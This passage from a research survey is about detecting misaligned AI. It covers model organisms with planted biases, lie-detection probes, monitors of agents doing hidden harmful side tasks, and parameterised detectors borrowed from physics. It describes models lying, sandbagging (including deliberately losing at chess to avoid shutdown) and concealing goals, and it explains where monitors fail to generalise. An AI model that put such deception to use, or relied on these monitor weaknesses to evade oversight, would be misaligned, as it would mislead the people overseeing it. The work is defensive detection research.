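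The detector that scored 0.65 was a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?". The probe performed well when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same gender secret, and its performance dropped sharply only when they trained the secret into the model. This is direct evidence that the same behaviour can look different inside the model depending on how it was produced. The other two detectors failed on the gender secret whether it was prompted or trained.

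### What the training recipe leaves behind

Even an organism with the right belief may carry marks of its training that no naturally misaligned model would have. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria. The organism should show the target behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the general abilities of the base model it was made from. Its reasoning and activations should also look natural. To test this, they check whether a language model can tell the organism's reasoning from the base model's, and whether the average difference between the two models' activations on unrelated web text reveals what the organism was trained to do.

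Wang and colleagues first examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The original researchers had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce target answers. The organisms followed their rules but kept only 86% of the base model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained them with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and both scores improved significantly.

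They then built medical organisms with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and compared several training recipes. Preference optimisation again did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the organisms kept more of their medical knowledge. Earlier work had recommended mixing in ordinary chat data to hide the signs of narrow training. In these organisms, adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the style of the added data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning traces contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

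The best results came from averaging the organism's weights with those of the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

One organism's bias by patients' age was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as without averaging, and became too weak only at 0.6 or below. As the share of the base model rose, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 matches the base model.

The 100-dimensional example from the previous section shows why such traces matter for a detector. Suppose the real failure shifts a transcript by 3 in one direction, and the training recipe adds a second shift at right angles to it. A linear probe trained on the organism will point between the two. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, recall is as follows:

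| Shift added by the recipe | Recall on the organism | Recall on the real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 16% |

If a detector relies on traces of the training recipe, its test result can improve even as it gets worse at detecting the real failure. One safeguard is to train a harmless model with the same recipe and include its transcripts among the ordinary cases, so that the recipe's traces no longer separate the two groups. *Telling FIBS* allows this kind of comparison because it includes two specially trained models, only one of which lies.

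More natural organisms are not consistently easier or harder to catch. Among 163 medical organisms, an interpretability tool detected more bias in racially biased organisms that had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It detected less in gender-biased organisms that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). A score measured on a damaged organism could therefore be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations, and that researchers could over-optimise the measures of realism. The criteria also depend on the assumption that a realistic misaligned model otherwise resembles its base model, which may not hold if the misalignment arises during long training that changes much else.

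### Choosing which failures to build

No single organism is likely to pass every test, so developers need a varied collection. Varying the topic of the misbehaviour is easy, but varying how the goal got into the model is more useful. Researchers can state the goal in a prompt, train the behaviour directly, or train on documents that give the model a reason to misbehave without rewarding it for misbehaving. They can also vary the evidence that somebody is watching, from an explicit notice to a subtle clue. If a model misbehaves only when it seems to be unobserved, and does so across many kinds of clue, the behaviour is less likely to be a reflex. Variations on one scenario with one organism share the same quirks, so a hundred of them don't count as a hundred independent tests.

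*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants gave low ratings to simple transcripts of models told to deceive, which they considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

Developers must also choose which failures to list. Many hypotheses come from arguments about how training could go wrong. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, for instance, breaks stories of AI takeover into parts, such as a model acquiring a bad goal, hiding it, and recognising when it is being trained. It proposes demonstrating each part separately before combining them.

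Other failures come as a surprise, and emergent misalignment is the main example. In the original experiments, published in 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer trying to predict the effects of that training data would probably have listed only insecure code. Researchers have since used the effect to make model organisms, because narrow training can produce misbehaviour that nobody trained for directly.

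In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict such effects before training. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and estimates the probability that the training will make that failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 of these forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. To find the answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option. They count a failure as having emerged if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often than before, and by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning produces.

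Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROC scores between 0.48 and 0.65. A better method has one AI agent inspect the dataset and write a report, from which a language model scores how deliberately the data pushes towards the failure in question. A simple statistical model, a logistic regression, then combines four numbers:

- how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs
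- the score for this failure
- the highest score for any failure, as a measure of a general push towards misbehaviour
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before training

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out datasets and held-out stronger models. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set balanced between failures that emerged and failures that didn't.

That is good enough to help a developer decide which organisms to build first or how to weight the hypotheses in a mixture, but not to justify leaving a failure off the list. The multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, the filtered models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit. Every training run used supervised fine-tuning on about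 1,000 examples, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning or much larger datasets.

Someone also has to specify which failure the forecaster should look for. Scoring the general push towards misbehaviour may avoid this requirement, since that score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that emerged. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some failure modes during training and checking whether the forecaster can still flag datasets that cause them, but leave that to future work.

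## Training one detector on many hypothesised failures

A mixed detector learns from the pooled transcripts of many model organisms, without information about which organism produced each transcript. Researchers hope it will also catch failures outside the pool. This has worked fairly well in physics, but the results with language models conflict.

### What a mixed detector learns

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the training examples are misaligned, and a fraction $w_i$ of those come from hypothesis $i$, which has distribution $p_i$. The misaligned examples as a whole then follow the mixture $m(z) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(z)$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges the classifier $-\log c(z)$ for each misaligned example to which it gives the score $c(z)$, and $-\log(1-c(z))$ for each ordinary one. The cheapest score at any point $z$ is the share of the training examples there that are misaligned:

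$$c(z) = \frac{\pi\,m(z)}{\pi\,m(z) + (1-\pi)\,p_b(z)}$$

This score increases with $m(z)/p_b(z)$. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, it therefore ranks transcripts by the weighted average of likelihood ratios derived from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The weights act as a prior over hypotheses, and whoever assembles the training set chooses that prior, knowingly or not. If the pool has ten times as many examples of flattery as of sabotage, a sabotage transcript needs a likelihood ratio ten times as high to get the same score. Hollinsworth and colleagues capped each of their 28 families of transcripts at 8,000 rows to balance them, but usable training rows still range from 1,394 to 7,522 per family, so the largest family has more than five times the weight of the smallest.

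The detector may still catch a failure outside the pool, even though that failure has no weight in the mixture. Recall on the true failure is the probability that one of its transcripts lands where $m(z)/p_b(z)$ is above the threshold, that is, where a hypothesised failure is much more common than ordinary behaviour. So mixing should work when the true failure shares features with the pool. Where the training set has almost no examples of either class, the classifier is extrapolating, and the data don't determine its score.

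### Mixing theories at the collider

Caron and colleagues describe their mixture as a prior built from the work of the whole theory community. None of the theories has to be right, as long as some contain part of the truth. They also saw a risk that including such a wide range of signals would badly reduce sensitivity to any one of them.

They simulated 116 signals from 31 models, using several settings of each model's free parameters. Some models were complete versions of supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. Others added only a particle or two to the Standard Model. They deliberately kept the selection general, choosing typical models with a good spread of visible outcomes and random parameters near the limit of what the collider could detect.

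Physicists usually sort events before classifying them, and Caron and colleagues used four such selections. All four require missing momentum, a sign that something left the detector without being seen. A signal counts towards a selection only if enough of its events pass that selection.

| Selection | Signals in the training pool |
|---|---|
| At least four jets | 37 |
| Three leptons (electrons or muons) | 51 |
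| Two leptons | 18 |
| Looser cuts on momentum only | 71 |

Every signal contributed 10,000 events, so all signals had equal weight and theories with more signals had more weight in total. Of the 51 signals in the three-lepton selection, 32 came from three of the simpler models, which appear in the list at many different masses. Those three models therefore made up almost two thirds of the prior.

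The classifier was a boosted decision tree, which adds up the outputs of thousands of small decision trees and can learn curved boundaries. Its inputs were the missing momentum, the number of particles of each type, and the energies and directions of the leading particles. Caron and colleagues added signals to the pool a few at a time, in five random orders, and tested each classifier on about 20 signals from the Dark Machines challenge, an earlier community benchmark for detectors trained without signal examples. The benchmark had about a billion simulated Standard Model events.

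In the four-jet and momentum-only selections, the median AUROC stopped improving at about ten signals, and the two-lepton selection behaved similarly. In the three-lepton selection, the median AUROC stayed between roughly 0.5 and 0.65 whatever the training data. The single-signal detectors did badly in that selection, and training on a mix of signals did not fix this.

For comparison, Caron and colleagues trained 360 classifiers on one signal each. These generally had a lower median AUROC than the mixed detector, even when the single signal supplied as many events as the whole mixture. A few matched the mixed detector on particular test signals because their training signal happened to leave similar traces, but others did very poorly on the same test signals. A physicist who has to choose one theory to train on can't know in advance how well the resulting detector will work, so the mixture's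 main advantage is its consistency.

The comparison with unsupervised methods was closer. Caron and colleagues scored each detector by its significance improvement (recall divided by the square root of the false-positive rate), taking the best value over three thresholds and all the selections in which a signal appeared. On the known test signals, the mixed detectors had better worst-case and median scores than the unsupervised ones, but some unsupervised detectors had a higher best score.

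The challenge also had a secret dataset. Caron and colleagues sent their scores to the person who held the labels, and still didn't know them when they published. On this data the mixed detectors again beat the single-signal ones and did better than many unsupervised methods, but the best unsupervised methods beat every supervised detector. The secret round included only unsupervised methods that had already done well, so the supervised detectors faced stronger competition. Caron and colleagues recommend that physicists run both supervised and unsupervised searches.

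The known test signals resembled some of the training signals. Caron and colleagues avoided picking training signals with the test set in mind, but they attribute the good results on it to a training pool with sufficiently similar signatures. One test signal was a pair of hypothetical partners of the top quark with a mass of 1,000 GeV, and the training pool contained the same process at 560 and 1,560 GeV. Interpolating between two masses is easier than detecting a process nobody has proposed. The secret data may better indicate how well detectors would find such a process, and the mixed detectors had a smaller advantage on that data.

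### Why the gains might level off

The 100-dimensional example from earlier can show what shared features would do. Each failure again shifts a transcript by a distance of 3, but now the directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between any two failures is $\rho$, because each shift has one part that all failures share and another part of its own. The detector is a simple linear one that points from the average ordinary transcript to the average misaligned one. If the pool contains $k$ failures, the cosine between the detector's direction and a new failure is

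$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the parts that belong to single failures average out and the shared part remains. The cosine approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ and can't go beyond it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is as follows:

| Failures in the pool | Failure in the pool ($\rho = 0.5$) | New failure ($\rho = 0.5$) | New failure ($\rho = 0.1$) | New failure ($\rho = 0$) |
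|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 46% | 38% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 43% | 41% | 7% | 1% |

When the overlap is large, about ten failures give most of the benefit, much as they did at the collider. When the overlap is small, recall keeps rising as the pool grows but stays low, and when there is no overlap, the size of the pool makes no difference. The second column falls partly because the detector is linear, but even a flexible detector cannot learn the part of a new failure that appears in none of its examples.

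So a developer would like to know $\rho$ for real failures, and experiments on lie detection give some indication of it.

### Lie detectors that learned only their own lies

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated correctly under neutral questioning, denied abilities they had, changed their answers to agree with a user, or gave invented reasons for a choice. In one setting, a model believed it would be shut down if its chess rating rose too high, and it picked a bad move over a checkmate in two moves.

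They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with A or B. They chose Gemma because it left room for improvement. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. They trained each detector on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per split, and tested it on the other half.

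The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in its training data. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than the same model with a good prompt, and more rounds of training didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Combining more datasets to make the training data more varied didn't improve results on held-out types either.

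Detectors did transfer between some kinds of lie. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in an ASCII task also worked on the deliberately bad chess, and in both cases the model claims to be less able than it is. But detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie.

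They offer three possible explanations. First, a model may lack access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, the prompt contained examples in which a star marked the correct option. The model chose a starred wrong option and justified it without mentioning the star. If the part of the model that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a plausible reason and has no knowledge of a lie for the detector to find. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. Third, a role or a pressured prompt may change what the model believes, so the detector learns to recognise a change of context.

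If any of these is right, the examples share the label "lie" but have little in common inside the model. In the table above, $\rho$ would then be close to zero for many pairs, and a larger pool would be unlikely to help. That fits most of the results, but the lack of any gain from more varied data is harder to explain. The pairwise results show that some lie types are related, so a larger pool should sometimes include a type related to the held-out one and improve its detection. A few such improvements may not be visible in the average over all held-out types.

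The results of this experiment may also not generalise to other kinds of detector or to larger models. Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights instead of the full model, and they think detectors that read a model's internal representations might do better. Model size mattered a great deal. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no training on lies.

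### Liars' Bench and a lie-detection contest

Hopkins and colleagues followed up a negative result from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive responses that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It includes both lies that models told because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained into them. According to Cooney and colleagues, activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings.

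Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead. EleutherAI, an AI research group, objects that this definition includes some odd cases, such as a model that explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. A pool built on this definition mixes open play-acting with concealment, and there is little reason to expect the two to look alike inside a model.

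EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors and tested them on two hidden validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table gives the mean AUROC over three model families. The judge is Qwen 3.5 9B, a small language model that reads the conversation.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's baseline judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Contest's best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
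| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals added | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI also trained more than ten linear probes, mostly on the organisers' development data. The probes often did well on that data but fell to chance or below on the hidden sets. After the contest, EleutherAI ran the five probes it still had on a collection of 28 kinds of deception. Each probe did very well on some kinds but fell below chance on at least one. The group concluded that a single catch-all probe doesn't work, and suggested using a set of narrow probes instead, for features such as a very short reply or a reversal partway through.

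The development data came from many model organisms but was not very varied. Of the 23 development sets in EleutherAI's list, 21 contain short false statements of fact, such as a claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. The other two contain the same kind of falsehood in a more theatrical style. A pool like this covers close to one hypothesis, so counting its organisms or datasets may overstate its breadth.

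The probes that fell below chance are also a problem for the simplest version of the shared-features explanation. A new failure with nothing in common with the pool should give an AUROC of about 0.5. A lower AUROC requires the new failure to share a feature with the pool in reverse, so that honest cases look more like the training lies than the new lies do. This corresponds to an angle of more than 90 degrees in the geometric picture.

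The judge avoided this problem because it didn't have to learn from examples what lying looks like. EleutherAI's version first answers the user's question itself, with the assistant's reply hidden, and later checks the reply's claims against its own knowledge. That works for lies about facts covered by the judge's knowledge. It even worked on 120 conversations EleutherAI built in which the reply contained no evidence, because the model always gave the same "I don't know" reply. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROC scores of 0.66 to 0.76. They apparently used their own knowledge to estimate which questions the other model could probably answer. That knowledge doesn't help a judge when an agent leaves something out of a long report on work that only the agent has seen.

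### Measuring the overlap between lies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the shared-features explanation most directly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones in five domains: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lies, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In what they call expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement would violate the user's expectation.

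Probes trained on any of the five domains worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five domains, well below chance. It had learned the shared feature in reverse, because the statements labelled "lie" in that dataset are literally true.

Ying and colleagues then compared the directions of the probes. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, but these activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of more than 8,000 dimensions. A version that takes this into account uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

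$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\,a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\,b}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation, so for linear probes, transfer depends almost entirely on how much the directions overlap, consistent with the explanation. But calculating the measure requires a probe trained on the target failure, so a developer can't use it to predict how well a detector will do on a failure nobody has seen.

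A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, including the two on which the other probes had failed. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has some general directions for truth, which probes trained on narrow data fail to find. They also cite a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results across tasks. Varied training data appears to help a probe find what the domains have in common. But the probe trained on all the domains had seen sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies in training, so its success on them doesn't test whether it can detect an unseen failure. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

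The overlap for a given kind of lie can also change as the monitored model is trained further. Probes from the factual, logical, definitional and fictional domains detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, before it was trained as an assistant, and 0.62 in the finished assistant. Further training can therefore weaken a mixed detector even if the pool stays the same.

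### A large pool that did transfer

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results. They trained their probes on the 163,016 transcripts described earlier, most of which are simple and artificial, and tested them on AI agents doing realistic work in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In half or more of the runs, the agent's system prompt contained instructions to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside the user's. The probes scored each step of the agent's work.

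On SHADE-Arena, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, one type of probe had an AUROC between 0.972 and 0.991 on three agents, slightly above every such monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this type of probe had a recall of 66%, 73% and 92% on those agents. The probes' training data contained no hidden side tasks of this sort.

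Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two further experiments to investigate why the probes transferred. In the first, they kept all 28 families and varied the number of training rows. Performance improved with more rows and was still rising at the full size, though the gain between 39,000 and 153,000 rows was usually 0.01 or less. In the second, they kept the number of rows fixed and varied the number of families from 1 to 28, in ten random orders. Adding families made surprisingly little difference, with a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons. With 6,000 rows, the clear gains from using more than one family were between 0.016 and 0.049. With 39,000 rows, going from 14 to 28 families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

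If one randomly chosen family does almost as well as 28, the families must have a lot in common with each other and with the test. This dataset's success therefore doesn't show that a varied pool is what matters.

A likely reason is the form of the examples. In 19 of the 28 families, which hold 76% of the rows, the transcript ends with an added question about honesty and a short answer. At test time, Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise add a question after each of the agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and measure how much the probe's score differs between "Yes" and "No". A one-word denial is nearly the same act whether the agent stole a password or fabricated a citation. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants rated this approach highly because it moves the problem to a setting where lie detectors may be more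 reliable.

This lets developers increase the overlap without predicting the failure, if the model knows what it did and represents its denial as false. It won't help if the model has no access to the reasons for its behaviour, as in the starred-answer setting. The questions also have to suit the case. Long tasks caused false alarms on BashArena, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. A developer looking for an unknown failure may not think to ask about that.

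The size of the monitored model may also explain the difference from Hopkins and colleagues' results. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 models and found that all four improved with model capability, at least on prompted lies. Larger models may represent their own falsehoods more consistently, in which case a detector trained on even a narrow pool would transfer better.

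Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried their probes on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, plus one of their own. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately does badly at maths. This looks like a large improvement on the earlier detectors, although Cooney and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the choice of threshold. The improvement may not come from the training pool, because a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two answers, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

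### One general probe or several specific ones

Even if a mixed detector transfers, it may be less sensitive than a more specific one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) estimates this loss of sensitivity with probes on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. Each probe learns from pairs of system prompts, one honest and one deceptive, followed by the same statement of fact. Some of the 57 pairs describe a particular kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure, while others only vary the wording.

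Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and words to read. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On this evidence, a variety of topics is easy to produce but adds little, and the kind of dishonesty in the examples matters much more.

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets, several of them from Liars' Bench. The standard probe from earlier work had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. When they chose the best specialised probe for each dataset, the mean was 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of models that lie under pressure about facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 on it, which is below chance, and a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

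The 0.797 overestimates real performance, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each specialised probe after seeing the results on the test data, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Their general probe is also not fully a mixed detector, since it was trained on one prompt pair rather than a pool. But in further tests on synthetic data, they chose the specialised probe in advance based on the known type of deception, and it still often beat the standard probe. They advise organisations to decide which threats concern them most and use probes that match. A developer can do this for failures on the list, but cannot tell which specialised probe to use for a failure that nobody has described.

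## Detectors that take the hypothesis as an input

Specialised detectors can beat general ones, but only if the developer knows which one to use. A parameterised detector combines many specialised detectors in a single network, with an extra input that selects between them. An ordinary detector computes a score $f(z)$ from a transcript or particle collision $z$, while a parameterised detector computes $f(z,\theta)$, where $\theta$ describes the hypothesis. The same collision can then score highly as a candidate for a heavy particle and poorly as a candidate for a light one. A mixed detector may train on the same examples, but without $\theta$ it gives each case a single score averaged over all the hypotheses.

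### One network for many masses

*Parameterized Machine Learning for High-Energy Physics* (Baldi, Cranmer and colleagues, 2016) tests this on a hypothetical particle X that decays into a top quark and its antiparticle. Nobody knows what mass X would have, so the paper uses the mass as $\theta$. Standard Model collisions also produce pairs of top quarks, which are the main background. The signal differs from this background because the total mass of its decay products clusters around the mass of X, so a network tuned to a light X favors events in the wrong mass range when X is heavy.

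Physicists already had ways to deal with an unknown mass, each with a drawback. A network trained at one intermediate mass performs worse the further the true mass is from it. Training one network on an unlabelled mixture of masses blurs the signal. Separate networks trained at several masses work well at those masses but don't cover the ones in between, and the results jump where physicists switch from one network to the next.

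Baldi and colleagues began with a toy problem that has a single measurement. The background is spread evenly, and the signal is a narrow bell curve centred on $\theta$. They trained a network on examples with $\theta$ at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It was just as accurate at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, where it had seen no examples, because it had learned how the bell curve moves as $\theta$ changes.

The full test used seven million simulated collisions, half of them signal, with masses of 500, 750, 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 GeV. At 1,000 GeV, the parameterised network matched a dedicated network trained only at that mass. Baldi and colleagues then removed every 1,000 GeV example from the parameterised network's training data, and its performance at that mass stayed the same. A mixed network trained on all five masses did worse at every mass they tested.

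This result is stronger than any mixed detector achieved in the previous section, but Baldi and colleagues always set the parameterised network's $\theta$ to the true mass, which physicists wouldn't know in a real search.

### Which hypothesis goes with an ordinary case

A background collision contains no particle X, so it has no true value of $\theta$. Baldi and colleagues gave each background event a random mass, drawn from the same distribution as the signal masses. If $p(\theta)$ is that distribution and the two classes are the same size, the ideal score is

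$$f(z,\theta) = \frac{p_s(z|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p_s(z|\theta)\,p(\theta) + p_b(z)\,p(\theta)} = \frac{p_s(z|\theta)}{p_s(z|\theta) + p_b(z)}$$

The factor $p(\theta)$ cancels, so $\theta$ alone carries no information about the class. For any fixed $\theta$, the score ranks cases by the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis. The number of examples of a hypothesis only affects how well the network learns it and, unlike in a mixed detector, doesn't change its weight.

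Anzalone, Diotalevi and Bonacorsi (2022), in *Improving Parametric Neural Networks for High-Energy Physics (and Beyond)*, showed what can happen when the two distributions differ. They gave background events any mass between 500 and 1,500 GeV but kept signal events at the five original values. Without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), the network classified both its training and its validation data almost perfectly, probably by learning that a mass such as 612 GeV always meant background. A network trained this way could hardly interpolate, but stronger regularisation and larger training batches fixed the problem.

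AI developers could easily make the same mistake by pairing every misaligned transcript with a description of its failure and every ordinary transcript with a blank. The detector can then get a perfect training score just by checking whether the description is blank. Ordinary transcripts therefore need realistic descriptions too.

Anzalone and colleagues also found that leaving out only one mass can make interpolation look easier than it is. In a harsher test, they trained a network on one mass and tested it on the other four. The average loss in AUROC was at most 8% for four of the five training masses, but more than 30% for 500 GeV, because such light particles leave very different traces from the heavier ones. They recommend leaving out almost half the masses, for instance every second one. They also describe the dataset, from Baldi and colleagues, as rather simple, so the perfect interpolation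 at 1,000 GeV may be hard to repeat on a more difficult problem.

### When nobody knows the right setting

In the earlier example with ten candidate directions, the unknown $\theta$ is the choice of direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the parameterised detector's recall was 75% with the correct direction and 1% with a wrong one.

Scanning all ten settings gives 47%. Averaging the likelihood ratios over the settings gives the best possible average recall on single transcripts, but the result is the same as the ideal mixed detector. So when each transcript must be judged alone and $\theta$ could be anything on the list, a parameterised detector has no advantage in principle over a sufficiently flexible mixed detector. The parameterised detector does show which hypothesis fits best, which may help a reviewer.

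The third option, fitting $\theta$ to the data, can do better if many cases share the same $\theta$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are misaligned, all in the same direction. At the usual threshold, the correct setting flags about 75 of them and 99 ordinary transcripts, or 174 in total. Each of the other nine settings flags about 100, give or take 10. The correct setting is obvious, and the developer can get back to 75% recall by using it alone. With only ten misaligned transcripts, the correct setting would flag about 107, which could easily happen by chance.

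A shared $\theta$ is a natural assumption in physics, where every X particle has the same mass. It is also fairly plausible for one AI model with one hidden goal, because every copy of the model has the same weights. It is less plausible for a collection of unrelated mistakes.

### Fitting the hypothesis to unlabelled data

Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024), in *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, turned this idea into a method called Prior-Assisted Weak Supervision. They tested it on data from the LHC Olympics, a public benchmark for anomaly searches. In the signal, a very heavy particle decays into two lighter ones, X and Y, each of which produces a jet. Their $\theta$ consists of the mass of X, the mass of Y, and how often Y decays into three quarks instead of two. They simulated 144 combinations of masses for each type of decay, with about 100,000 events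 per combination.

The first step is to train a parameterised classifier on these labelled simulations and convert its output into a likelihood ratio $\Lambda(z|\theta)$. The second step uses unlabelled data, of which an unknown fraction $\mu$ is signal, and a reference sample of pure background. If the reference sample is as large as the background in the data, the ideal score for telling the two samples apart is

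$$\frac{\mu\,\Lambda(z|\theta) + (1-\mu)}{\mu\,\Lambda(z|\theta) + 2(1-\mu)}$$

Cheng and colleagues freeze the classifier's weights and adjust only $\mu$ and $\theta$, four numbers in total, until this score separates the two samples as well as possible. An ordinary weakly supervised network also learns to tell data from background, but it trains without simulated signals and has to learn tens of thousands of weights from the few signal events in the data.

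Once the signal made up about 0.1% of events, the method matched a dedicated classifier trained on the exact signal. It detected signals more than ten times weaker than the ordinary weakly supervised network could. When Cheng and colleagues added ten measurements of pure noise, the ordinary network needed a signal about ten times stronger than before, while their method was unaffected because its classifier had already learned which measurements matter. At a signal fraction of 0.03%, even the dedicated classifier could raise the significance only to about 2, which left little room for improvement.

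The fit also estimates the masses, but detection can still work when those estimates are wrong. When the masses of X and Y differ, swapping them gives a second good fit, and the classifier remains very effective at the swapped values because the jets look nearly the same. Detection depends on whether the chosen hypothesis leaves traces similar to the true one's.

Cheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the large trials factor of a scan because gradient descent tries far fewer values of $\theta$. But the fit still picks the $\theta$ that best suits the data, and it will find one even when the data are pure background. Fitting on one part of the data and looking for an excess in another guards against this, and their split into training, validation and test data makes it possible.

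All of these gains require the true signal to be in the family. Cheng and colleagues found that the classifier did not extrapolate well to masses outside its training range. They don't consider this conclusive, because the decay products of heavier particles spread beyond a single jet, which changes the measurements in other ways too. They leave for future work signals that are similar to the family but not in it. In the ten-direction example, the method would miss a failure along an eleventh direction, just as the scan would, because the fit can only select from the ten.

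### Describing the hypothesis in words

In place of a numerical parameter $\theta$ such as mass, a developer can give the detector a description of the misbehaviour in a written policy, a rubric or a question. The prompted models that nearly matched the fine-tuned lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues were simple detectors of this kind.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to read a policy and a conversation and decide whether the assistant broke any of the policy's rules. Many of the rules are commercial, such as "Do not give discounts". They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. The 543 test cases use rules that are not in the training set.

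F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. Their largest model had an F1 score of 73.1 on the unseen rules, while guard models built around fixed categories of harm scored between 13.1 and 51.1. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model not trained on these data, scored 70.1, so much of the ability to apply a new rule seems to come from general language training.

Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model on different data and tested it on both unseen rules and WildGuard, a standard safety benchmark:

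| Training data | F1 on unseen rules | F1 on WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Safety data | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Written rules | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Half of each | 66.7 | 77.2 |

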